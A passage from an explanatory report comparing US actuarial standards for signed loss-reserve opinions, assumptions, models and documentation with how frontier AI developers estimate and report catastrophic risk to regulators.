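# Professional standards for the risk estimates AI developers submit to regulators

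## Risk estimates, safety cases and the actuarial profession

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They now produce risk reports, partly by choice and partly under laws in California, New York and the European Union. These reports assess the severe harm the developers' models could cause, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or an AI system that escapes human control. No profession sets rules for how these companies' staff make the assessments, who checks them, or who signs them. Insurance has had such rules for decades. Actuaries, who estimate what insurers and pension funds will have to pay in future, work under binding standards and can lose their professional standing for breaking them.

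### Risk in numbers and in words

A risk estimate states how likely a defined harm is and how severe it would be. This follows the usual definition of risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The estimate may be given in numbers, ranges or words, all of which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists some of the code's examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A risk estimate that gives or clearly implies a numerical probability is a probability claim.

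Officials can interpret a verbal risk estimate in very different ways. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that the chance of its model contributing to an attack with 1,000 deaths in the coming year is "very low". One official could reasonably take this to mean one in a hundred, and another one in a million. The expected toll for the year is ten deaths on the first reading and a thousandth of a death on the second. If the developer writes "one in 10,000" instead, both officials can compare the figure with a limit and ask how the developer arrived at it. With enough such estimates, they could also test calibration by counting how often the events happened.

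Readers interpret ordinary expressions of probability differently. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reported on an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned percentages to such phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, although it has an official British definition, a 40 to 50 percent chance, which helps only readers who know it.

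Ziosi and colleagues also point out that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. An estimate of "one in 10,000" looks the same whether it rests on thirty years of accident records or an afternoon's discussion among five engineers. A regulator therefore needs to know how the estimate was made, which is what actuarial rules mostly address.

### Thresholds and safety cases

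A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer or regulator says a system must not be built or released. Several industries set numerical thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

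AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk. OpenAI's framework has a "High" tier for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" tier for models that could open unprecedented new ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues write that these frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds.

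A developer can test whether a model gives useful answers about virology, but it cannot test how many people will die as a result. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI risk estimates were still too unreliable to determine decisions. They advised companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm, but for biological risks it still lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

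A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method grew up in energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics there objected that design rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

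- the scope, meaning the system and the conditions under which the argument holds;
- the objectives that the system must meet to count as safe enough;
- the arguments that it meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments.

Their illustrative sketch for an AI model sets an objective of less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To support this, experts decide which abilities a model would need to do such harm, and tests then show that the model lacks them. The one in ten million figure is not calculated from the test results. It holds only if the experts correctly judged which abilities are needed, and a regulator that receives the document must either trust their judgment or find its own experts.

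### Why insurance regulators rely on actuaries

Insurance regulators have had a version of this problem for much longer. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so it has to estimate what it owes. An insurer that holds $500 million and reports that its outstanding claims will cost $450 million appears solvent. If the claims eventually cost $550 million, it was short of money all along, and its policyholders may learn this only when payments stop. In the meantime, the lower estimate raises the company's reported profits, which gives its managers a reason to prefer it. The regulator sees the estimate but can hardly rebuild it from the claim files of every company it supervises.

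Making these estimates is a large part of what actuaries do. According to *Actuaries*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, they estimate the probability and likely cost of events such as death, sickness, accidents and natural disasters, calculate the reserves an insurer needs, and work out whether it has enough money to pay future claims. They held about 33,600 jobs in the United States in 2024, 78 percent in finance and insurance. Reaching the first level of certification can take up to seven years, and full fellowship several more. Actuaries also give US regulators signed opinions on whether an insurer's loss reserves, the money set aside for claims that have occurred but are not yet paid, are reasonable.

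Actuaries gained this standing fairly recently. Until 1965 anyone in the United States could practice as an actuary, and New York's superintendent of insurance complained that the law required "no more proof of the actuary's competence" than Roman law had. *The Academy and the Web of Professionalism* (Wildsmith, 2017) recounts how actuaries founded the American Academy of Actuaries in 1965 to certify competence, and how the national association of state insurance commissioners backed its search for official recognition the next year. By 1975 seventeen states accepted membership as a qualification for signing the annual statements of life and health insurers.

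The rest of the structure came slowly. In 1983 the Academy's president still described the state of practice standards as "actuarial anarchy". The profession gained a permanent board to write standards in 1988 and a disciplinary board in 1991, but the five US actuarial organizations did not all adopt the same code of conduct until 2001. Wildsmith, a former Academy president who admires the result, says openly that the Academy's leaders wanted to write their own rules before government did. *The Life of an ASOP*, a guide in the magazine *The Actuary* to how the profession makes its standards, still lists sparing legislatures and regulators the need to set standards as one of the aims.

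### Four kinds of rule

The US profession rests on rules about qualification, practice, conduct and discipline.

Qualification rules determine who may do the work. An actuary needs education and experience in the specific kind of work, so a specialist in American health insurance cannot assume that she is qualified to practice in China. Since 2008 the US qualification standards have covered any opinion that an actuary gives in the course of professional work and intends the recipient to rely on, whether or not a regulator sees it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2009) requires actuaries to be qualified for an assignment even if no qualification standard exists for that type of work. This requirement would apply to an actuary whom an AI company asked to assess its models.

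Rules of practice concern how an actuary does the work. In the United States, these are the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs). The Actuarial Standards Board has had sole authority to issue them since its founding, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Board's introductory standard, *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013), explains that ASOPs identify what an actuary should consider, document and disclose, but do not dictate a result. Two actuaries who follow the same standard from the same facts can reach different reasonable answers. An actuary may also depart from a standard if she discloses the departure in the prescribed way.

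Two concepts in ASOP No. 1, materiality and reliance, matter for any comparison with AI. An item is material if omitting or misstating it could influence a decision by an intended user of the work. Reliance means using other people's information or judgment in good faith, and disclosing this where the standards call for it. An actuary can comply with all of this and still be badly wrong, so the requirements are looser than the word "standard" suggests. They do let the reader see the choices behind an estimate and the name of the person who made them.

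The Academy's code of conduct has fourteen precepts governing behavior toward clients, colleagues and the public. Every actuarial communication must clearly identify the actuary responsible for it. An actuary with a conflict of interest may go ahead only if she can still act fairly, has disclosed the conflict to the affected clients and employers, and has their express agreement. She must take reasonable steps to keep others from using her work to mislead. If she knows of an apparent material violation by another actuary and cannot resolve it by talking to him, she must report it, unless reporting would break the law or reveal confidential information. In an industry as secretive as AI, that exception could remove much of the duty to report.

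The other rules have force because actuaries can be disciplined for breaking them. The first chairman of the standards board, Ronald Bornhuetter, warned that without enforcement the board was "wasting its time". The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline* describes the current nine-member disciplinary board, which investigates complaints, counsels actuaries and recommends penalties ranging from a private reprimand to expulsion. The organizations to which the actuary belongs decide whether to impose them. Investigations are confidential, and much of the board's work is advice; it answered 96 requests for guidance in 2015. The profession cannot jail anyone, and expulsion is a serious penalty only because regulators and clients care about membership.

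### Professional and technical standards

A professional standard sets binding rules for how individual members of a profession do and report their work, and a disciplinary body enforces it. Most standards that come up in discussions of AI are technical standards, which apply to products or organizations. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, ISO 31000 covers risk management in organizations generally, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and were largely written before general-purpose models appeared.

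Technical and professional standards assign responsibility differently when someone inside a company thinks an official estimate is too low. Under a technical standard, the company is responsible for complying, and an employee with doubts takes them to a manager. An actuary has obligations of her own that still apply when she changes employers, and she risks her professional standing if she signs work she believes is misleading. But a professional standard does not directly make a product safe, and someone else must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

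Developers' safety frameworks are neither type, since each company writes its own. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardized external audits.

### Could such rules govern AI risk estimates?

One argument for applying actuarial-style rules to what AI developers tell regulators about risk is that developers and insurers face similar incentives. Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical risk threshold may tempt a company to produce artificially low estimates, and an insurer faces much the same temptation when estimating its reserves. Several actuarial remedies, such as stating assumptions, disclosing conflicts of interest and naming the person responsible, can be applied without accident statistics.

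The main argument against such standards is that actuaries usually start from a record of past claims, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues say that risk modeling for frontier AI is at an early stage and that the proper use and limits of expert judgment in it are underexplored. A professional's signature could give a guess more authority than it deserves. There is also no established body of qualified AI risk assessors to expel anyone from, and American actuaries took 26 years after founding their Academy to set up a disciplinary board.

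Nine cases bear on the question, four from actuarial practice and five from AI. The signed opinion on loss reserves is the closest insurance equivalent of a developer's filing, and the rules on assumptions, models and documentation govern the work that supports such opinions. Actuaries who use hurricane and terrorism models work in areas where past losses are a poor guide, which is closer to the position of AI developers. Equitable Life and American long-term care insurance went badly wrong despite the involvement of actuaries, so they are useful for judging how well the rules work.

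The new AI filing laws show what regulators can already demand. Anthropic's risk reports, together with outside reviews by the evaluation organization METR, show what one developer provides. Research on numerical thresholds and on confidence in safety cases bears on whether anyone can support a probability claim about AI, and proposals for licensed assessors address who might sign such a claim. A more direct test is to take the opinion an actuary signs for an insurer and try to complete it for an AI model.

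## The signed opinion on US insurers' loss reserves

Each year, an actuary signs an opinion for state regulators on whether the loss reserves chosen by an insurer's managers are reasonable. This Statement of Actuarial Opinion accompanies the annual financial statements of nearly all US property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and legal liability. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) calculates that these insurers held almost $500 billion in loss reserves in 2013.

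Part of a reserve comes from claims adjusters, who estimate the remaining cost of each reported claim. The rest comes from statistics and models, and includes estimates for accidents that nobody has reported yet. Inadequate reserves have caused a high percentage of insolvencies among these insurers, according to the consulting actuary Edie in *How (and Why) to Read a Statement of Actuarial Opinion*. Regulators introduced the opinion in the mid-1970s after several such companies failed, according to the background notes in ASOP No. 36, the binding standard for this work (Actuarial Standards Board, *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense*, 2024).

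State regulators set the content of the opinion through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The fullest text of the current rules is NAIC's *Actuarial Opinion*, a July 2025 draft of the 2026 instructions. NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) contains the changes that regulators later adopted. They revise the list of accepted exams, some disclosures and the rules on using other people's analysis, but not the procedures for appointing and replacing the actuary, the types of opinion or the rule on errors. An NAIC working group adopted them on March 5, 2026, for annual statements from 2026 onward, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Accounting Practices and Procedures (E) Task Force* (2026).

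### Appointment and qualification

The insurer's board of directors must appoint the actuary, whose title is Appointed Actuary, by December 31 of the year the opinion covers. Within five business days of a first appointment, the company must notify the insurance commissioner of its home state. In the notice, the company gives the actuary's name and title, states who appointed her and when, and confirms that she is qualified.

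The actuary who signs the opinion must meet the profession's requirements for this type of opinion and hold a designation that the NAIC accepts. A fellow of the Casualty Actuarial Society, for example, must normally have passed the society's exam on US regulation and financial reporting. The actuary must also belong to an actuarial organization that holds members to the profession's code of conduct and takes part in its disciplinary system. An insurance commissioner can approve someone who does not meet these conditions, but the insurer must then attach the approval letter to the opinion every year.

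The actuary must also show the board how she qualifies, including her experience with the kind of reserves her opinion covers. The board must document its review, and regulators may inspect that record. Each year she attests that she has kept up her continuing education, and the actuarial societies publish these attestations.

An insurer with less than $1 million in annual premiums and less than $1 million in reserves may file an officer's sworn statement of those amounts instead of the opinion. Other insurers can apply for an exemption if the opinion would cost too much relative to their capital or premiums.

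### The four paragraphs

The opinion has four required parts: identification, scope, opinion and relevant comments. Each is called a paragraph, though some are much longer. In the identification paragraph, the actuary states her relationship to the company, her qualifications and the date the board appointed her.

In the scope paragraph, the actuary identifies the reserves she examined, which she lists with dollar amounts in an attached exhibit. She gives the date through which she considered new information and names the person at the company who prepared her data. The July 2025 draft still required that person to be an officer of the company, but the NAIC's adopted text accepts any named individual. She says that she evaluated the data for reasonableness and consistency and reconciled it with Schedule P, the claims history in the company's annual statement. She does not vouch for every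 claim file, but a regulator who later finds bad data knows who prepared it.

In the opinion paragraph, the actuary states whether the reserves meet the state's insurance laws, whether the company computed them under accepted actuarial standards, and whether they make a "reasonable provision" for what it owes. The third point is usually the one in doubt, according to Edie. If she used another actuary's analysis for a material part of the reserves, she must give that person's name, credential and affiliation. If she used the work of someone who is not an actuary, such as a modeler, she must name that person too and describe the analysis.

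NAIC's working group on the opinion considers the relevant comments its most valuable part. In these comments, the actuary describes the main risks to the particular company's reserves. The instructions rule out broad remarks about the economy, the courts or politics. She might write that most of the company's policies cover a single state, or that its claims take many years to settle. In NAIC's draft *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), regulators say they generally expect her to discuss significant risks as they stand before the company applies its controls. She must also comment on whether reinsurers, which insure the insurer, will pay their share, and on any significant change in her methods or assumptions.

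She then signs and dates the document, adding her printed name, employer, address, telephone number and email address.

### Five types of opinion

The actuary must choose one of five types of opinion and enter its letter code in a second exhibit. Suppose she has analyzed a company's claims and concluded that any reserve between $92 million and $110 million would be reasonable.

- **Reasonable (R).** If the insurer carries $95 million, the amount is inside her range and she signs a reasonable opinion. She would sign the same opinion at $92 million or at $110 million.
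- **Inadequate (I).** If the insurer carries $88 million, she must state that this is not a reasonable provision and disclose her minimum, $92 million. Anyone reading the opinion can see that the company is at least $4 million short.
- **Excessive (E).** If the insurer carries $115 million, she must again state that the provision is not reasonable, and disclose her maximum, $110 million. An insurer might hold too much in order to defer taxes or to save profit for a worse year.
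- **Qualified (Q).** Suppose $6 million of the $95 million is for old pollution claims that she cannot reasonably estimate. She identifies the item, the amount and her reason, and then states whether the remaining $89 million is reasonable for the other claims. She does not have to qualify her opinion if she reasonably believes that the item is unlikely to be material.
- **No opinion (N).** If the data, analyses or assumptions are too poor to support any conclusion, she may say so and explain why.

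Edie writes that excessive opinions and statements of no opinion are rare, and that the alternatives to a reasonable opinion are "generally not good" for the company.

The range in this example covers reasonable estimates, so it is narrower than the range of possible outcomes. The claims could eventually cost $130 million even if $110 million was a reasonable upper limit when the actuary set it. She is judging a number that management chose. She may calculate her own best estimate, but she cannot make the company adopt it.

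### The materiality standard

A reasonable reserve can still turn out to be much too low, so the actuary must also address the "risk of material adverse deviation". This is the risk that claims will exceed the reserve by an amount large enough to matter. She sets that amount in advance as her materiality standard, and she must disclose it in dollars and explain its basis.

ASOP No. 36 leaves the choice to her but suggests options such as a percentage of the reserves, a percentage of the insurer's surplus (its assets minus its liabilities), or the loss that would trigger action by the regulator. Suppose the company in the example has a surplus of $50 million and she sets the standard at 20 percent of that, or $10 million.

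She then adds the standard to the carried reserves. If the total is still within her range of reasonable estimates, she should find a significant risk. If the total is above her range, she uses her judgment and may still find one.

| Carried reserves | Type of opinion | Reserves plus $10 million | Significant risk of material adverse deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 million | Inadequate | $98 million, within the range | Yes |
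| $95 million | Reasonable | $105 million, within the range | Yes |
| $115 million | Excessive | $125 million, above the range | Her judgment |

The company with a $95 million reserve therefore gets a reasonable opinion and a warning. The two are consistent because the reserve is a defensible estimate, but some equally defensible estimates are at least $10 million higher.

The answer depends heavily on the materiality standard. With $95 million in reserves, the answer is yes for any standard up to $15 million. If the actuary chose $20 million instead, reserves plus the standard would total $115 million, and she could answer no without changing her analysis. A regulator can at least see the choice, since the exhibit shows the standard and the company's surplus a few lines apart.

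The actuary never has to state a probability. She gives the size of the harm in dollars but describes its likelihood only as "significant" or not, and neither the NAIC's instructions nor ASOP No. 36 defines "significant" as a percentage. Regulators now require her to comment whether or not she finds a significant risk, while in 2010 she had to comment only if she found one.

### What only the regulator and the board see

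The opinion includes a letter code but usually not the range behind it. In states that require it, the actuary also files a confidential summary, due by March 15 unless the state sets a later date. According to NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026), the summary contains her range, her best estimate if she calculated one, the company's carried reserves and the difference between them. If her best estimate is $101 million, the regulator learns that a company carrying $95 million in reserves, with an apparently clean opinion, is $6 million below it. Under the worksheet, analysts compare such a gap with the materiality standard and with the company's surplus, and here the gap would be 12 percent of surplus.

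A longer Actuarial Report supports the opinion. It must show the analysis from the basic data to the conclusions, in enough detail for another actuary in the same field to evaluate it. Separate actuarial standards cover its documentation and the models behind it. In their 2026 guidance, regulators say that a phrase such as "actuarial judgment" is not enough to support an assumption and that they want a reason. They also say they should be able to rely on the report instead of making their own estimates.

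Under the adopted instructions, the actuary must also state in the report the dollar amount and percentage of the reserve that are based on analysis done outside her direction, whether she reviewed that work, and what she concluded. A regulator can then tell whether she examined the reserve figure herself or accepted most of it from someone else.

For seven years, the company must keep the report and its working papers available for regulators to examine. The report is confidential because it contains proprietary information, but a commissioner can obtain it within two weeks of asking, and the board also has access. The actuary must report to the directors every year, and the minutes should record how she did so.

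In 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's criticized this secrecy, arguing that insurers should publish their estimates of future liabilities as ranges (PropertyCasualty360, *S&P Report Blasts Actuaries*, 2003). An NAIC task force had already voted a year earlier to require best estimates or ranges in the supporting report (Sclafane, *NAIC Moves On Actuarial Opinion Change*, 2002). But investors and policyholders still see a range limit only when the actuary finds the reserves inadequate or excessive.

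### Replacing the actuary

An insurer that dislikes its actuary's conclusion could look for another actuary. The company with $88 million in reserves might drop an actuary whose range starts at $92 million and appoint one whose range starts at $85 million. The new actuary could then sign, in good faith, an opinion that the reserves are reasonable, and the regulator might never learn of the first actuary's objection.

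NAIC's rules make this harder to hide. When the board replaces an Appointed Actuary, the insurer must notify the insurance commissioner of its home state within five business days. Within ten more business days, it must state in a letter whether it disagreed with her about the content of the opinion in the previous 24 months. This includes disagreements about the risk of material adverse deviation, the type of opinion, its wording, the procedures and the quality of the data. The letter must describe each disagreement and how it ended, even if it was resolved to the actuary's satisfaction.

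In the same ten days, the insurer must ask the former actuary to state in writing whether she agrees with its account. She has ten business days to reply, and the insurer must forward her reply to the commissioner. A company can still dismiss an actuary for being too cautious, but it must report the dispute knowing that she can contradict its account.

The deadlines were looser in 1992, when a company had 30 days to report that it had replaced its appointed actuary (Casualty Actuarial Society, *Role of the Appointed Actuary*, 1992).

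Under regulators' guidance, companies need not report routine discussions during the work, such as company comments that lead the actuary to revise a draft. Regulators are interested in material differences between her final estimates and the carried reserves. This is sensible, but if managers persuade an actuary to lower her range before she finishes, the company may have no disagreement to report. The letters also do nothing to stop an insurer from choosing an actuary who will go along with management and keeping her.

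### Errors and wrong forecasts

The American Academy of Actuaries describes loss reserves as estimates at a point in time, and the final cost of the claims will almost always differ. NAIC therefore considers an opinion to be in error only if the actuary relied on facts that were wrong on the balance sheet date and would have withheld or materially changed the opinion had she known the correct ones. An opinion is not in error merely because actual results differ from the projection or because of later events.

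Suppose the company carried $95 million and the actuary signed an opinion that the reserves were reasonable. In June she learns that the data file omitted several hundred open injury claims, which would have raised her minimum to $99 million. Her opinion was in error, because with those claims included she would have called the reserves inadequate. Suppose instead that the data was complete, but a court ruling in June raised the cost of injury claims and brought the total to $125 million. The reserve was $30 million too low, but the opinion was not in error.

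The rule also excludes assumptions. If the actuary assumed that medical costs would rise by 3 percent a year and they rose by 8 percent, she has no error to report under this definition, however poor the assumption was. The guidance does advise companies to contact the regulator about mistakes outside the definition, and says that a revised opinion may sometimes be appropriate.

Once the actuary determines that there was an error, she has five business days to notify the board or its audit committee in writing. This duty applies to errors discovered between the issue of the opinion and December 31 of that year. When the company receives her amended opinion, it has five business days to forward it to the commissioner and send the actuary a copy of the filing. If she does not receive the copy in that time, she must contact the commissioner herself within the next five business days.

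If she knows that the data was wrong but not whether the error changes her conclusion, she and the company must work quickly to find out. If, within ten business days, the company has not provided the corrected data and other support, including money for the extra work, she should notify the board and the commissioner. The company therefore cannot prevent the notice by refusing to pay for the analysis.

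An actuary who sends such a notice may anger her employer or client, and an investor might sue her over what she wrote. Under NAIC's instructions, she is not liable to anyone for statements made in a good-faith effort to comply with these duties. This protection is part of the rule on errors and does not cover the opinion itself.

Under the narrow definition, an actuary can be wrong every year without ever being "in error". Regulators deal with this partly by looking for patterns. If a company's estimates for earlier years rose by more than 5 percent of its surplus in at least three of the past five years, the actuary must identify the main causes in her confidential summary. For a company with a surplus of $50 million, that means increases of more than $2.5 million. Regulators do not accept "reserve strengthening" as an explanation for unusual increases, because it only restates that the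 reserves went up. The test uses the company's reserves, not the actuary's own estimates, but the guidance suggests comparing the two. These checks work because insurers eventually pay the claims and the result is known.

### Should the signer be an employee?

The Appointed Actuary may be an employee of the insurer or an outside consultant. She discloses which by entering E or C in the exhibit.

The case for employees is that they know the business. An actuary who works at the company can learn that the claims department has started settling cases faster, or that a new product is attracting riskier customers, before either shows up in the data. A consultant also has reasons to please the company, since it pays her fee and can replace her. In the Actuaries Institute's *Reflections of an Appointed Actuary in GI*, an Australian actuary credits the profession with making the role "equally available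 and reliable" to employees and consultants.

The argument against having an employee sign the opinion is that the employee's salary, promotion and perhaps bonus depend on managers who may want a lower reserve. In its 2003 report, Standard & Poor's suggested outside consultants as a partial remedy for the industry's reserving problems.

Studies comparing insurers' original reserves with the amounts later needed have had mixed results on whether in-house actuaries are associated with lower reserves. Weiss, Cheng and Lin, in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, found that US insurers with in-house actuaries signing the opinion tended to set reserves lower relative to eventual costs than insurers with external ones. But Li, Kelly and Kleffner (2012), in *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary*, found no systematic difference among Canadian insurers from 1995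 to 2010. Insurers also choose which kind of actuary to appoint, so a difference between the two groups may not be caused by the actuary.

Kamiya and Milidonis studied only US insurers with in-house signers, from 2007 to 2014, and compared actuaries who were also company officers with those who were not. Officers help run the company, and their pay usually depends more on its performance. Judged five years later, both groups' companies had set aside too much on average, but the officers' companies had a smaller excess and had more often set aside too little. Kamiya and Milidonis linked the difference to incentives to manage taxes and reported earnings, and concluded that the officers' interests as managers had outweighed their independence as actuaries.

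An officer's role in management is therefore a more specific concern than employment itself. NAIC's exhibit does not show whether an actuary is an officer, because an officer and a junior employee would both enter E. To find out, a regulator has to read the identification paragraph, where the actuary describes her relationship to the company.

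## US actuarial rules on assumptions, models and documentation

Two general standards apply to the much larger body of work behind the signed opinion on loss reserves. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010) covers communications, meaning what an actuary tells the people who rely on her. The board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in force since October 2020, covers models and their assumptions. Both also apply to actuaries who value pensions or set health insurance premiums. They are easier to try out on AI than the rules on reserves because they depend less on the details of insurance claims.

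Most requirements in the actuarial standards use the word "should", and an actuary who departs from them materially must disclose what she did differently, why, and with what effect. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism Counts, March 2020* (2020) reminded members that the profession's code of conduct requires their communications to satisfy the applicable standards.

### The named actuary and her report

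Like the code of conduct, ASOP No. 41 calls for every communication to name the responsible actuary. She may also name her firm, but this does not change her responsibility. James Gutterman, who wrote about the standard as a member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, says actuaries should feel that what they communicate "reflects upon them personally".

If an actuary intends anyone to rely on her findings, she should complete an actuarial report. The report can be a single document or a collection of emails and spreadsheets, as long as she tells the reader which ones belong to it. In it she identifies her methods, procedures, assumptions and data clearly enough for another actuary in the same practice area to judge whether the work is reasonable.

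Suppose an actuary writes that the cost of injury claims will rise by 6 percent a year "based on experience". A second actuary would have little basis for judging that figure. He could judge it if she showed ten years of average payments and explained why she had left one year out. Her report should give enough detail for another actuary to appraise the figure, though no one is required to do so.

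As in a reserve opinion, the actuary should also give the information date, the date through which she considered data. If she learns of an important event after that date but before she issues the report, and revising her findings is impractical, she should disclose the event. An assessor who followed this rule for an AI model might have to write that testing ended on March 1 and that the developer gave the model new tools on March 10.

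An actuary who is not financially, organizationally or otherwise independent should disclose any relevant facts that are not apparent. Readers may already know that she works for the company, for example, but not that her bonus depends on its profits. The rule also applies when she acts, or may appear to act, as an advocate.

If an actuary later reaches a materially different result on the same issue, she should say that the earlier one is no longer valid and explain why it changed. If she gives the new result orally, she should follow up in writing. Under the same rule, an AI company that changed its estimate from "one in 10,000" to "one in 1,000" in its next report would have to point out the change and explain it.

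### Assumptions that someone else chose

An actuary is responsible for every assumption and method in her report unless she discloses otherwise. If she doesn't say who chose an assumption, readers may treat it as hers. This matters because clients and managers often choose assumptions, and they may have a stake in the result.

Suppose an insurer's managers tell her to assume that medical costs will rise by 3 percent a year. ASOP No. 41 gives her three choices:

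- If 3 percent does not conflict significantly with what she would consider reasonable, she has no further duty to disclose anything about it.
- If it does conflict significantly, she must say so. She should also identify the assumption, the party who set it, and the reason that party set it instead of her.
- If she cannot judge the figure without substantial work beyond her assignment, or is not qualified to judge it, she should disclose that.

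If a virologist gave an actuary an estimate of how much an AI model helps with a biological weapon, the actuary would usually have to make the last of these disclosures. Her report would then show that no one with an actuary's professional duties had vouched for the estimate.

The rules allow an actuary to use an assumption she believes is wrong, provided she discloses this. In a deliberately extreme example from Gutterman, a city's pension board tries to reduce its deficit by telling its actuary to use the Northampton Table, an eighteenth-century mortality table that assumes pensioners die far earlier than they do now. The plan's liabilities fall by half. The actuary can decline the work. If she accepts it, Gutterman suggests that she state prominently, rather than in a footnote to an exhibit, that the table is unreasonable. She could also insist that anyone who passes on the report include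 all of it, so that a local journalist could see why the liabilities had fallen.

An actuary has a weaker duty to disclose when the law prescribes an assumption. She should name the law, identify the assumption, and state that she prepared the report in accordance with the law. ASOP No. 41 does not require her to add that the assumption is unreasonable, although another standard may require her to address this. If a government form has no room for her disclosures, she should put them in a separate document such as a cover letter. Under the same rule, if a regulator prescribed a probability or a method for AI developers, theSIGNER of the estimate would have no duty to say when it was unreasonable.

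### Data from other people

Under ASOP No. 23, the standard on data quality, an actuary may also rely on data she did not collect, provided she says so. She has to check that the data is reasonable and consistent but does not normally have to audit it in full, as with the data behind a reserve opinion.

Gutterman describes an actuary who must certify that a health insurer's premium increases for small employers comply with state law. An underwriter gives her a list of 500 employers, with each one's renewal date and percentage increase. She sorts the increases by size and date, asks about outliers, and compares quarterly averages with the insurer's general rate changes that year. She may also check a small sample against the original files. In her letter she describes her tests and discloses that she relied on the underwriter's list. She keeps her working papers in case a problem appears later.

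An outside assessor could check an AI developer's test results in much the same way, by looking for odd scores and comparing a sample with the original transcripts. This would catch a badly compiled spreadsheet, but would be less likely to reveal that the developer had left out an entire set of unfavorable tests if the assessor did not know about them.

### Choosing the inputs to a model

ASOP No. 56 defines a model broadly, as a simplified representation of relationships among real-world variables, entities or events. The representation can use statistical, scientific or non-quantitative concepts. The standard applies when the actuary judges that relying on the model's output has a material effect for its intended users.

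When she sets an assumption for which she takes responsibility, she should consider these sources:

1. actual experience, adjusted to the circumstances she is modeling, if it is available, relevant and sufficiently reliable;
2. if it is not, other relevant and reliable experience, such as that of the whole industry;
3. expectations or estimates about the future, including those derived from market data;
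4. other relevant sources.

An insurer that has covered homes in Ohio for thirty years can start with its own claims. A new insurer would look at other companies' claims, and either insurer might also use forecasts of building costs. An assessor estimating the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI system would find almost no data on past events and would depend mainly on forecasts and expert opinion. ASOP No. 56 does not forbid this, and it sets no minimum quality of evidence below which an actuary must refuse to produce a number. She should, however, understand the known weaknesses of her assumptions and any limits of the data that could matter.

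The assumptions in a model run should, where appropriate, be reasonably consistent with one another. For example, an actuary who assumed high inflation when projecting investment returns but low inflation when projecting claims would be using the more favorable assumption each time. An actuary who knows of a material inconsistency should disclose it and any known reasons for it. When reusing a model, she should check, where practical, whether the earlier inputs are still appropriate.

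### Reasonable assumptions and an unreasonable total

An actuary should also look at the output as a whole before deciding that her assumptions are reasonable together. ASOP No. 56 warns that optimism or conservatism in several assumptions can produce an unreasonable result even when each looks acceptable.

Suppose an actuary multiplies five numbers to estimate the cost of past injuries that nobody has yet reported to the insurer. For each number, the evidence supports any value within 10 percent of a central estimate, and she chooses the one that makes the result lowest.

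| Assumption | Central estimate | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unreported claims | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share that lead to a payment | 60% | 54% |
| Average payment at today's prices | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Multiplier for price rises before payment | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| Share of the cost left after recoveries from others | 80% | 72% |
| **Total cost** | **$33.6 million** | **$19.8 million** |

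Each choice is only 10 percent below its central estimate, but the total is 41 percent below the central total, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. If the central estimates proved right, the insurer would be $13.8 million short. A reviewer checking the table row by row would have no strong objection to any single choice. But if errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all five would be low only about 3 percent of the time.

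The actuary could detect the problem by comparing the total with the cost of similar claims from earlier years. If those claims had cost between $30 million and $37 million, an estimate of $19.8 million would need a very good explanation.

An estimate of the risk from an AI-assisted attack may also be the product of several uncertain numbers, such as the chance that someone attempts it and the chance that each stage succeeds. These are much harder to estimate to within 10 percent. If each of five probabilities were set at half its true value, the result would be 32 times too low, and a risk of one in 1,000 would be estimated at one in 32,000. Nobody has a record of past totals to check the estimate against.

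### Testing the model and relying on experts

An actuary should test a model enough to ensure that it reasonably represents what she means to model. The tests may include reconciling the inputs with their sources, checking formulas, and comparing the results with earlier runs. She may also run sensitivity tests, changing important assumptions and checking whether the output changes as expected.

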